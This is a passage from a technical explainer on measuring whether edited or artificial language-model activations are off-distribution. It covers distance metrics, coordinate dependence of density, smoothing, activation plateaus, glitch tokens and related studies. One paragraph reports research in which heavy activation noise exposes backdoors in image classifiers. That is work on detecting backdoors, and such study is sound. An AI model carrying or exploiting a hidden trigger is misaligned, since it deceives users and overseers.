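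An average distance doesn't show how the departure is spread across states. If 99% of altered states match natural ones exactly and the remaining 1% are 50 units away, the earth mover's distance is 0.5, the same as if every state had shifted by half a unit in one direction. Grant and colleagues note that this distance did not necessarily agree with their visual impression of divergence. When they tested adding mean differences to Llama 3 8B, they plotted layer 10 because it had the smallest distance, but the altered states in the plot still look separate from the natural ones.

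A natural comparison helps, but it doesn't remove the problem with the mean. In the 2,048-dimensional Gaussian, two independent samples of 1,000 states have an earth mover's distance of at least about 60, because no state has a close counterpart in the other sample. If one sample is replaced with 1,000 copies of the mean, the distance falls to about 45, so the copies score as closer to natural than a fresh natural sample does.

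The Fréchet distance catches that substitution easily. It uses only the means and covariance matrices of the two samples:

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Machine-learning papers usually report the Fréchet distance in squared form, as here. Copies of the mean have no spread, so their Fréchet distance from the Gaussian is 2,048.

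The Fréchet distance does not capture a distribution's shape. The coordinate from the earlier example clusters around −5 in one context and +5 in another. A single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 26 has the same mean and variance as the pooled activations, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. But about 16% of the Gaussian's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 0.003% of the natural activations.

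Luo and colleagues also use this distance to judge artificial states, with 50,000 states per comparison. For the smaller Llama model, SAE reconstructions scored 1.99, and states that their largest generative model produced from pure noise scored 0.53. For the larger Llama model, the scores were 6.91 and 5.93. All four exceed the distance between natural sets given earlier for the same model (0.22 for the smaller, 2.60 for the larger). The SAE did worse even though it started from real activations, which is good evidence that its reconstructions distort the mean or covariance more, but the scores can't show which reconstructions are unusual.

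### Why low density alone cannot define an outlier

All the difficulties so far could in principle come from using the wrong score or having too little data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density has a deeper problem, which would remain if a researcher knew the true density exactly:

1. Whether something is an outlier is a fact about the thing, not about how we describe it. With unlimited data, an invertible change of coordinates loses no information, so it shouldn't change the verdict.
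2. The probability of a set doesn't change either. If $f$ is the change of coordinates and $A$ is any set of states, $h$ falls in $A$ exactly when $f(h)$ falls in $f(A)$. A set with a probability of 1% keeps that probability.
3. Density does change. It falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ squeezes them together:

$$p_{f}(f(h)) = \frac{p(h)}{\left|\det J_f(h)\right|}$$

4. A rule that flags low-density states can therefore flag different states in different coordinates. So low density alone can't be what makes something an outlier.

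In the formula, $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and its determinant measures how much $f$ expands volume near $h$. Fixing the size of the outlier set at 5% of the probability doesn't determine which states belong to it, because infinitely many sets have that size. A density threshold selects one of them, but which one can depend on the coordinates.

One map makes the difficulty very plain by giving every state the same density. Return to the two coordinates with a correlation of 0.99, and call them $z_1$ and $z_2$. Replace $z_1$ with the probability that a natural value is below it. Then replace $z_2$ with the probability that a natural value is below it given $z_1$:

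$$u_1 = \Phi(z_1), \qquad u_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{z_2 - 0.99\,z_1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.99^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. The map is invertible and spreads natural states evenly over a square with sides of length 1. The point (2, 2) goes to about (0.98, 0.56), and (2, −2) goes to about (0.98, $10^{-175}$). Both now have a density of exactly 1. Both also pass the typicality test, because every point in the square has the same log-density as the average. Someone who knows how the map was built can still see that (2, −2) lands extremely close to an edge. But being near an edge is suspicious only because this map sends extreme values there, and the density doesn't contain that information.

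Le Lan and Dinh show that, under mild conditions, one can construct coordinates in which the density equals almost any chosen positive function, so density can rank states in any order. They also show that this problem remains when the final distribution is fixed, because in two or more dimensions a continuous invertible map can exchange the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Converting activations to a standard Gaussian and testing them there therefore doesn't solve the problem, since many conversions produce the same Gaussian but can give the same state different densities.

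These maps are contrived, and many ordinary maps preserve the ranking by density. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* that a linear map does so because it expands volume by the same factor everywhere. Linear maps include rotating activations and rescaling each coordinate, as Luo and colleagues do before training. Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under an invertible linear map if we recompute the mean and covariance, but Euclidean and nearest-neighbour distances can.

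A non-linear change of coordinates can easily make an anomaly detector fail. Kasieczka and colleagues, who work on searches for new particles, trained three detectors on two-dimensional Gaussian data, with the anomalies centred one standard deviation away in each coordinate. An autoencoder and a density model did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after a map to uniform coordinates, and after a map based on the hyperbolic tangent they systematically removed the anomalies they were meant to find. A classifier trained to separate ordinary data from a mixture containing anomalies performed equally well in all three coordinate systems. The effects of changing coordinates were smaller but not negligible with realistic collider data.

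This point is still standard in that field. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) lists coordinate dependence as an inherent limitation of methods that treat anomalies as regions of low density. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) repeats that perfect density estimation can't guarantee good detection.

### Likelihood ratios and Fisher information

One reply is to compare two densities. If $p$ is the density of natural states and $q$ is the density of some alternative distribution, the ratio $p(h)/q(h)$ is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same Jacobian factor, which cancels. The classifier in the particle experiment in effect estimated such a ratio.

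The result then depends on $q$. Suppose natural values follow a standard normal and we observe a 3. If the alternative is a normal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10, the observation is about nine times more likely under the alternative. If the alternative's standard deviation is 0.5, the observation is about 360,000 times more likely under the natural distribution. Le Lan and Dinh regard this dependence as an improvement over thresholding a density, which implicitly uses a uniform alternative. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, warn that the way $q is constructed often makes the result depend on coordinates again. One image method makes its alternative by replacing random pixels with uniform noise, and whether noise is uniform depends on how the image stores colour.

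Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physicists searching for unknown particles because they can usually generate as many altered states as they like. They could train a classifier to distinguish these from natural states and use it to estimate the density ratio between the two, which would compare natural states with an alternative that matters to the experiment. But the ratio would show only whether a state is more like those altered states than like natural ones, and a state unlike either could receive any score.

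Dauncey and colleagues develop a reply that needs no second distribution. Suppose a generative model with parameters $\theta$ supplies the density. They measure how strongly one data point would pull on those parameters, using the gradient $g(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. A change of coordinates adds a Jacobian term to the log-density, but that term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient. They then measure the gradient's size relative to its usual variation:

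$$g(x)^\top F_\theta^{-1} g(x), \qquad F_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[g(y)\,g(y)^\top\right]$$

$F_\theta$ is the Fisher information matrix. The formula has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, but applied to gradients instead of states. Its value should be large for a point that would require a large change to the model.

The exact version is impractical because the matrix would take up about 7,700 terabytes for an image model with 44 million parameters. Dauncey and colleagues instead compute the squared length of the gradient in each layer and compare it with the usual range for that layer. On single images with Glow models, this method beat the typicality test for 17 of 20 pairs of datasets. With diffusion models, neither method was consistently better. Both methods did worse than chance at identifying pictures of celebrities as off-distribution for a Glow model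 trained on a varied set of small photographs.

The gradient method removes one arbitrary choice but relies on another, the choice of generative model, because two models can fit the same data equally well with entirely different parameters. Dauncey and colleagues caution that a model's built-in assumptions about which data points are similar carry over into its parameters. Their experiments used only images. Applying the method to activations would require a generative model of activations, such as the one Luo and colleagues trained. The score would then partly reflect that model's design.

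### Does activation space have coordinates of its own?

Le Lan and Dinh's first premise is that coordinates are an arbitrary description of an underlying object. This is plausible for a photograph, since the same scene could be stored in many formats, but less obvious for an activation state, because later layers compute with the vector itself. If certain coordinates have a special role in that computation, a researcher has a reason to measure density in them.

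The architecture gives this idea some support. Layers read from the residual stream through linear maps, so, normalisation aside, we could apply any invertible linear map to the stream, not only a rotation, and adjust the weights to compensate. Such a change preserves the density ranking, so accepting the network's additive structure is enough to rule out the contrived non-linear maps.

Normalisation narrows the choice of coordinate system further. A transformer typically rescales the state before passing it to a layer. RMSNorm, one common method, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value. Rotating the coordinates wouldn't affect the result, but a general linear map would, because it changes relative lengths. This favours coordinate systems that differ only by a rotation and an overall change of units, and the order of Euclidean distances is the same in all of them. LayerNorm, the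 older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction.

Individual coordinates are special in practice, even though the architecture hardly requires it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes took values beyond ±6. They also measured kurtosis, which indicates how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. The kurtosis across a single vector's coordinates was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

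LayerNorm didn't cause the extreme coordinates, since a model with a rotation-invariant version of RMSNorm had tails at least as heavy. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams no longer had extreme coordinates. In the model that used the same rotation throughout, extreme values appeared instead in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The main suspected cause is Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, but the experiments don't prove it.

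These results are a reason to check coordinates individually, because a departure that barely affects the vector's total length may be obvious in a single coordinate. They are also a reason not to treat coordinates as interchangeable. But they don't show that any one coordinate has a non-Gaussian distribution across texts, because the kurtosis is calculated across the coordinates of one vector. A few coordinates with much larger variances than the rest would produce the same result even if each coordinate were Gaussian.

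Normalisation also doesn't settle which density to use. It removes most of the information about length, so a layer responds almost identically to two states that point in the same direction. It is therefore natural to describe a state by its length and direction, as researchers do when they report norms and cosine similarities separately. But the change to length and direction is non-linear, so it can change where density is highest. In the 2,048-dimensional Gaussian, density in the original coordinates is highest at the mean, while density as a function of length is highest at about 45.2 and falls to zero as the state approaches the mean. The network's design gives reasons for using either description, even though they place the mean at opposite extremes of density.

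## The noise level at which a state is judged

After choosing coordinates and a score, a researcher still has to choose a noise level. At zero noise, almost any altered state is off-manifold, even a natural state that has been slightly rounded.

### Smoothing the reference

Suppose natural states lie exactly on a curved 50-dimensional surface inside a 2,048-dimensional space. The surface has no volume, so Gaussian noise of any size moves a state off it with probability 1. On average, about 2.4% of the noise's squared length (50/2,048) lies along the surface.

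A smoothed reference gives the surface some thickness. We draw a state $h$ from the activation distribution $p$, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, and use the distribution of the results as the reference:

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(h)\;\mathcal{N}(y;\,h,\,\sigma^2 I)\;dh$$

The smoothed distribution is the activation distribution convolved with Gaussian noise. The noise adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance in every direction, so a direction with natural standard deviation $s$ has a smoothed standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$.

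A shift of 0.05 is 5 standard deviations along a direction in which natural states have a standard deviation of 0.01. Smoothing with noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the standard deviation along that direction to about 0.1005, so the same shift is then only about half a standard deviation. Along a direction with standard deviation 1, a shift of 5 is still almost 5 standard deviations after the same smoothing.

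The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to which shifts smoothing will hide. In 2,048 dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 4.5, but its component in any one direction is typically about 0.1. A shift of length 2 along our thin direction is less than half as long as the noise but is about 20 smoothed standard deviations.

Smoothing can also make the typicality test reject natural states. If all 2,048 directions had a natural standard deviation of 0.01, a natural state's squared Mahalanobis distance under the smoothed reference would average about 20, whereas samples from that reference average 2,048. The test would reject every natural state for being too close to the centre. To avoid this, we have to add noise to the state we are testing as well.

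A value of $\sigma$ is hard to interpret without its units. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scales its noise to the length of the residual stream vector, and reports that this length differs greatly between model families. The length is relatively large in StarCoder and Pythia models and smallest in OpenLLaMA. The paper suggests that StarCoder and Pythia are less robust because the noise added to them is larger in absolute terms. That explanation would make sense only if the amount of noise a model can tolerate doesn't grow in proportion to the length of its vectors.

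Whether noise is equal in every direction also depends on the coordinates. If we rescale the thin direction to have a standard deviation of 1, the shift of 0.05 becomes 5, and noise of 0.1 hardly reduces its size in standard deviations. Linear maps preserve the ranking of states by density, but after smoothing they do so only if we transform the noise too.

### Denoising as a pull towards the reference

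Denoising means estimating the original state $h$ from a noisy version $y$. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the posterior mean, the average of all the original states that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability given $y$. To find it, we differentiate the smoothed density:

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \int p(h)\;\mathcal{N}(y;\,h,\,\sigma^2 I)\;\frac{h - y}{\sigma^2}\;dh$$

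Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the right-hand side into the posterior average of $(h-y)/\sigma^2$. Rearranging gives a result that statisticians call Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla \log p_\sigma(y)$$

The gradient points in the direction where the smoothed log-density rises fastest, so denoising moves a state towards denser parts of the smoothed reference. Diffusion models, such as the one Luo and colleagues trained on activations, learn to take these steps.

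How far the pull goes depends on the natural spread in each direction. Suppose the data in one direction are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and we mix them half and half with unit noise, so that $y = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon$. The posterior mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid y] = \frac{2s^2}{s^2 + 1}\;y$$

Shifting $h$ by $\delta$ shifts $y$ by $\delta/2$, which shifts the estimate by $\delta\,s^2/(s^2+1)$. The estimate shifts by $\delta/2$ if $s = 1$, and by about $\delta/10{,}000$ if $s = 0.01$.

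In thin directions, denoising acts almost like a projection that removes the departure. But it also removes half of an ordinary departure in the wide direction, so natural states end up closer to the mean. A noise level between the two spreads works better. If we add noise of 0.1 without halving anything, the posterior mean keeps about 99% of a shift in the wide direction and about 1% of one in the thin direction.

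Denoising can also move a state to a place where no natural state occurs. Suppose the earlier coordinate, which clusters around −5 in one context and +5 in another, has a noisy value of 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the value almost certainly came from the upper cluster, and the posterior mean is about 3. With $\sigma = 10$, it could have come from either cluster, and the posterior mean is about 0.25, in the empty gap between them. The smoothed density also depends on the noise level. It is about 119,000 times lower at 0 than at +5 when $\sigma = 0.1$, but about 10% higher at 0 than at +5 when $\sigma = 10$.

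### Activation plateaus and stable regions

A smoothed reference reflects how much natural states vary, which can be a poor guide to how sensitive the network is. Suppose a later layer multiplies our thin direction by 100. Natural variation then changes that layer's output by about 1, while the shift of 0.05 changes it by 5. A researcher who smoothed with $\sigma = 0.1$ would dismiss that shift as half a standard deviation. It may be better to measure how large a perturbation the network tolerates.

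In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported early evidence of such a tolerance in GPT-2 Small. They ran the model on 10-token passages of web text, altered the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In the main version, they rotated the vector from 0° to 180° while keeping its length constant. They did this for real states and for artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

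For real states, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas for the artificial states they began to change immediately. A 40° rotation is a sizable edit that moves the state by about 68% of its own length. Heimersheim and Mendel called the flat stretch around a real state an activation plateau. They cautioned that the result might show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely off distribution.

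They also found that the plateau ended sooner when they moved a real state towards another real state than when they moved it in a random direction. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to the directions in which it represents information. In September 2024, Heimersheim added a note saying that he had become less confident in this comparison, because the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference. He did not withdraw the plateau result itself. His doubt came from *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024), which found that errors in SAE reconstructions no longer had an abnormally strong effect on predictions when compared with an improved baseline.

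Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real states in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If $A$ and $B$ are the states for two prompts after the first layer, they replaced the state at the last token with

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final-layer state moved from its original value. For prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For a sentence about "a cloud of mist" and the same one about "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

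Janiak and colleagues then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books. The median curve was almost straight in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models. Training therefore produces the effect, although the sharper curves could come from more regions or from more abrupt boundaries. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma.

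Later experiments on GPT-2 Large, posted online in 2025, located the source of the plateaus more precisely. The plateaus disappeared when the experimenters held the outputs of the feed-forward networks constant, but remained when they held the attention outputs constant. They also appeared in a version without LayerNorm. The plateaus became flatter with each layer between the intervention and the measurement, so a network's tolerance depends on where we measure the response. A perturbation that has vanished by the last layer may still be obvious one layer after it was made.

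### Heimersheim's puzzle

Heimersheim has since pointed out that these results are hard to reconcile with a popular theory of what activation states contain. In this theory, a state is a sum of features, which are directions that stand for things like a language or a topic. The network has many more features than dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but only a few features are active at once. The 2024 report on GPT-2 assumes roughly 100 active features out of about 20,000.

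Natural states would then occupy very little of the space. If there are eight features in three dimensions and exactly two are active at a time, the allowed states lie on 28 planes through the origin. In a real model, the allowed region would be more like a huge collection of intersecting subspaces, each with about 100 dimensions. Mixing two unrelated states $A$ and $B$ half and half gives a state with about 200 active features, each at half its usual strength. That mixture should be well outside the natural distribution. Even a small step from $A$ towards $B$ should begin to leave the distribution, but the models in these experiments tolerated large steps.

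Error correction may explain part of this. Features in superposition can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature produces a little spurious activity in others. A network that computes with such features would need to suppress weak activity, perhaps by ignoring any feature below some threshold. A mixture of 90% $A$ and 10% $B$ contains $B$'s features at a tenth of their strength, so the network could remove them and produce nearly the same output as for $A$. A random step would be even easier to correct, because its component along any one feature is typically about 1/28 of its length in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions.

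If the network is correcting errors, interpolated states are off-distribution but the network corrects for them, so a flat output is not evidence that a state is natural. Error correction explains less about the middle of the path, where both sets of features are at half strength. The example curves that Janiak and colleagues published show a single jump between two flat stretches, rather than the incoherent output that might be expected in the middle.

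States may also be less sparse than the theory assumes. Researchers often use linear probes to measure how far a state extends along one chosen direction. If most features are inactive most of the time, a probe for one feature should usually pick up only faint interference. Heimersheim notes that, in practice, probes give noticeable scores on most tokens, although a probe may be picking up several features at once, or its feature may always be active in the texts tested.

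*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory that activations are sparse sums of feature directions by building artificial states from SAE directions. States that matched the statistical and geometric properties of natural SAE features resembled real states more closely than simpler combinations did, but they still had no plateaus around them. A sparse sum of SAE directions is therefore not enough to make GPT-2 respond as it does to a real state. It is unclear whether the theory is wrong or the SAE's directions are not the ones the network uses.

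### Newer measurements of tolerance

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, returned to the question of sensitive directions with stronger baselines and six models from different families. They rotated states at an early layer and recorded the angle at which the response in the second-to-last layer crossed a threshold. They then compared pure directions with mixtures of two. With $x$ and $y$ as the amounts of each direction, in units chosen so that either one alone crosses the threshold at 1, they fitted the curve

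$$x^p + y^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, the plateau ends at the same distance along an even mixture as along a pure direction. If $p$ is greater than 2, the plateau extends further along the mixture, so the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them.

In Gemma-2-9B, directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", had a median exponent of 2.30, and the most active SAE directions had a median of 2.19. Random directions and the directions of greatest variance had exponents close to 2. Directions made by averaging differences between randomly paired natural states had a median of 2.02. This last control matters most given the doubts from 2024, because its directions have the covariance of natural states and lack only a shared concept.

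The effect is consistent but small. With an exponent of 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

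They acknowledge that plateaus might not be error correction. Later layers could instead be returning slightly off-manifold states to the manifold, without treating any fixed set of directions as special. They also found that the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response by the change in next-token probabilities. If a network has a noise level, it therefore varies by direction, and noise of equal size in all directions is a crude model of it.

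Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, 2026) asked whether natural states can be distinguished from good imitations by how a network responds to them. They made three kinds of artificial state for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first kind matched only the lengths of natural vectors. They made the second by shuffling each coordinate independently among natural states. They drew the third from a Gaussian with the natural mean and covariance, so its Fréchet distance from the natural states is zero apart from sampling error.

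Natural vectors nevertheless usually grew slightly in length as they passed through a block of layers, while shuffled and Gaussian ones tended to shrink at many layers. At each model's best layer, a threshold on this growth separated natural vectors from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A layer chosen in advance might do worse. Some of the experiments also removed all of the text except the marker at its start.

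Small changes to natural, shuffled and Gaussian states all had relatively little effect on the layers' output, so low sensitivity alone did not separate the groups. In the GPT-2 result, predictions changed immediately around Gaussian states, though the models and measurements differ too. Finlayson and colleagues did find a difference on the paths between states. A path from one natural state to another crossed a barrier where the layers stretched distances strongly, much like the boundary between two stable regions, while pairs of artificial states generally had no barrier between them.

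As the artificial states passed through more layers, their length began to grow more like that of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as a gradual correction that moves states into natural regions. The figures fit that interpretation, but similar growth doesn't make a state natural. The artificial states started with a mean and covariance similar to those of natural states, and that didn't make them natural either.

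A model's answers can also be used to find its noise level. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) gave models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. Each model did no better than chance until the noise reached a minimum size, which differed between models. With enough noise, every model was around 80% accurate or better, and most were perfect. Below the minimum, the noise did not affect the answer to this question, but it may still have affected the network.

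### From one input to the whole model

These experiments mostly study how far a state can move before the network stops responding as it did to the original. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, also consider what happens when the noise is so large that it drowns out the input. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise after every layer's activation function $\phi$, leaving the input and the weights alone. If $z_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes before applying $\phi$, the noisy state is

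$$\tilde{a}_\ell = \phi(z_\ell) + \sigma\,\xi_\ell$$

where every coordinate of $\xi_\ell$ is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution. They run the same input up to 1,000 times and count how often the network predicts each class.

They prove that, for inputs of bounded size, the noisy state at each layer splits into two parts:

$$\tilde{a}_\ell(x;\sigma) = \sigma v_\ell + r_\ell(x;\sigma), \qquad \lVert r_\ell(x;\sigma) \rVert \le B_\ell$$

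The vector $v_\ell$ depends on the weights and the noise but not on the input $x$. The remainder $r_\ell$ depends on the input, but its size can't exceed a bound $B_\ell$ that stays fixed as $\sigma$ grows, so the $v_\ell$ term dominates when there is enough noise. If the class favoured by $v$ leads by a margin $\delta$, and the rest of each class score is at most $C$ in size, every input receives the same label once $\sigma$ exceeds $2C/\delta$. Over many draws of noise, the predictions settle into a distribution that doesn't depend on the input. This is what Ren and colleagues mean by a move from sample-dependent to model-dependent behaviour.

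The proof covers networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, and the experiments cover only image classifiers. With small noise, a typical photograph of a horse kept its label, while predictions for an unusual one shifted towards "bird" or "airplane". In another test, Ren and colleagues removed all images of one class and gave its label to half the images of a second class, so both labels applied to the same kind of image. Activation noise moved predictions from one label to the other, but noise in the input or weights did not do so consistently.

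Ren and colleagues trained classifiers with backdoors, so that a trigger made them predict a chosen target class. When heavy noise was added to the activations, the convolutional networks predicted the target class almost every time, even without the trigger. This happened with all five attacks used to create the backdoors. Networks without backdoors spread their predictions over many classes. In a vision transformer, increasing the noise first concentrated the predictions on the target class, then partly spread them out again.

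States under such heavy noise are off-distribution by almost any standard, yet testing them revealed something about training that ordinary inputs would not have shown. The limiting predictions don't necessarily represent the learned distribution, because they depend on the kind of noise as well as the weights, although Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise gave similar results in these tests. The construction of $v_\ell$ also leaves out the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, so a preference for common classes stored in the final biases would fade along with the input. The backdoor finding may not carry over to language models, because they have attention and normalisation, unlike these classifiers, and because the result was weaker for the vision transformer.

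### Matching the analysis to the network's resolution

In *APEX*, adjusting the noise level moves the analysis between details of one input and properties of the whole model. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes deliberately building this kind of control into interpretability tools. It borrows the idea from renormalisation, a family of methods in physics for describing a system at successively coarser scales while preserving its large-scale behaviour. The paper is a research agenda and reports no new experiments.

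The proposal distinguishes two kinds of cutoff. An implicit cutoff is the finest detail that a trained network has learned to resolve. An explicit cutoff is one an analyst imposes, for example by choosing the size of an SAE's dictionary or keeping only the directions of greatest variance. Greenspan and colleagues argue that an explicit cutoff may be coarser than the implicit one but shouldn't be finer, because the extra detail wouldn't reflect structure in the network. In our terms, the $\sigma$ of a smoothed reference is an explicit cutoff, and plateaus are a possible sign of an implicit one.

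Greenspan and colleagues give diffusion models as their clearest example of a network with a natural scale, because training presents the data at an ordered series of noise levels. Coarse structure survives heavy noise, and fine detail appears only as the noise falls. For language models, which are not trained this way, they suggest several possible scales, including context length and the spectrum of correlations between activations. They leave open which of these matter and how they combine.

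The aim is to guarantee that perturbations confined to the directions judged irrelevant can't change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. A plateau experiment can't provide this guarantee, because it measures typical responses in a sample of directions and the guarantee must cover the worst direction. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove such bounds first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and accept that the bounds may weaken in realistic models. They also warn of what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink as the description becomes coarser but still affect large-scale behaviour. The thin direction that a later layer multiplies by 100 would be a simple case, since smoothing hides it but the network still uses it.

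## Unusual inputs and states that no input produces

Text that rarely occurs in a network's training data can put the network in an unusual state without anyone editing its activations. Such a state is still reachable, because an input produced it. A steered state, which is made by editing activations, might look ordinary even though no text would produce it.

### Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that makes a model's output inconsistent with its input. For example, the model may be unable to repeat the token when asked. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to training data in which they occur too rarely for the model to form a stable embedding, the vector with which a token enters the network. *GlitchMiner* (2024) lists typical signs, including embeddings that are unusually short or in an odd part of the embedding space.

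Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. They labelled a token a glitch if the model failed any of these tests, which 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's tokens and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's met. These figures probably overstate how many tokens are under-trained, because a model can also miscount the letters in a common word.

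*GlitchProber* (2024) compared 6,425 prompts containing glitch tokens with 6,425 containing normal tokens in Llama 2. In some attention heads, the attention values for normal tokens clustered in a low range, while those for glitch tokens were spread out irregularly. The feed-forward states for glitch tokens were also more scattered. Despite these group differences, some glitch tokens could still produce states that fall among the normal ones.

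Most of these failures disappear if the model receives the same text as different tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same characters, which fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average across ten models. They chose the sequences using the same three kinds of test, so this figure may overstate how well the method works, but prediction loss on natural text containing glitch tokens also fell by 8.4%. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the individual token's embedding, and the later layers can usually handle the same text when it is split into normal tokens.

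### Random, rare and difficult text

In a string of random tokens, each token may be common even though the sequence is not. Shuffling a real prompt isolates the effect of an unusual sequence because it changes only the order of the tokens. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) treats the states at all positions of a prompt as a cloud of points and estimates its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends locally. Shuffling the tokens increased this dimension.

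A reference built from single vectors could miss this change in intrinsic dimension, which depends on how the states are arranged relative to each other. But intrinsic dimension also correlated strongly with average surprisal, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. Ordinary text can also have high surprisal, so high intrinsic dimension alone doesn't mean a prompt is unnatural.

A language model's learned next-token distribution still favours some tokens when the prompt is meaningless. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) scores these distributions from 0, if every token is equally likely, to 1, if one token has all the probability. Across 31,200 generations from seven models, the distributions never became uniform, even when the prompt had no meaningful content.

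The score also varied between languages for reasons other than tokenisation. Text in a rare script may be unusual in a different way from a glitch token. Tokenisers often split unfamiliar characters into pieces of their byte encodings, and those pieces may be common in other text. If so, we would expect the pieces to have well-trained embeddings but to appear in rare combinations.

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied difficult inputs. They measured how much of the squared length of the last hidden state, the final-layer state at the last token, comes from its largest coordinates:

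$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k(h)} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $T_k(h)$ contains the $k$% of coordinates with the largest absolute values. For $k = 10$, a vector whose coordinates all have the same size scores 0.10, while one with Gaussian coordinates scores about 0.44.

Average scores rose with harder maths problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions, longer contexts, and contexts that contradicted what the model had learned. Contradictory contexts raised the top-10% score by about 0.05. Jin and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts. Its states first became more concentrated, then spread out again as it mastered the training data. They conclude that spread-out states are a sign of familiarity.

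The effect is noisy for individual inputs and appears mainly in the final layer, so we can't use it to judge whether one particular state is unusual. The score also changes if we rotate the coordinates. Difficulty is only a rough stand-in for rarity, since a hard exam question can be ordinary prose. The multiple-choice result is harder to interpret because extra options make the prompt longer, and longer contexts had the same effect on their own.

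### Inputs optimised to excite a feature

Researchers also search for inputs that excite a chosen feature as strongly as possible. *ContextBench* (2025) traces this idea to earlier work that synthesised images to activate particular neurons in image networks. With text, an unrestricted search can end in gibberish, so some methods reward fluency too. *ADAPT* (2026) describes one such method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. In our notation, and ignoring the treatment of the first token, it looks for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

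$$f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\log P_\theta(x)$$

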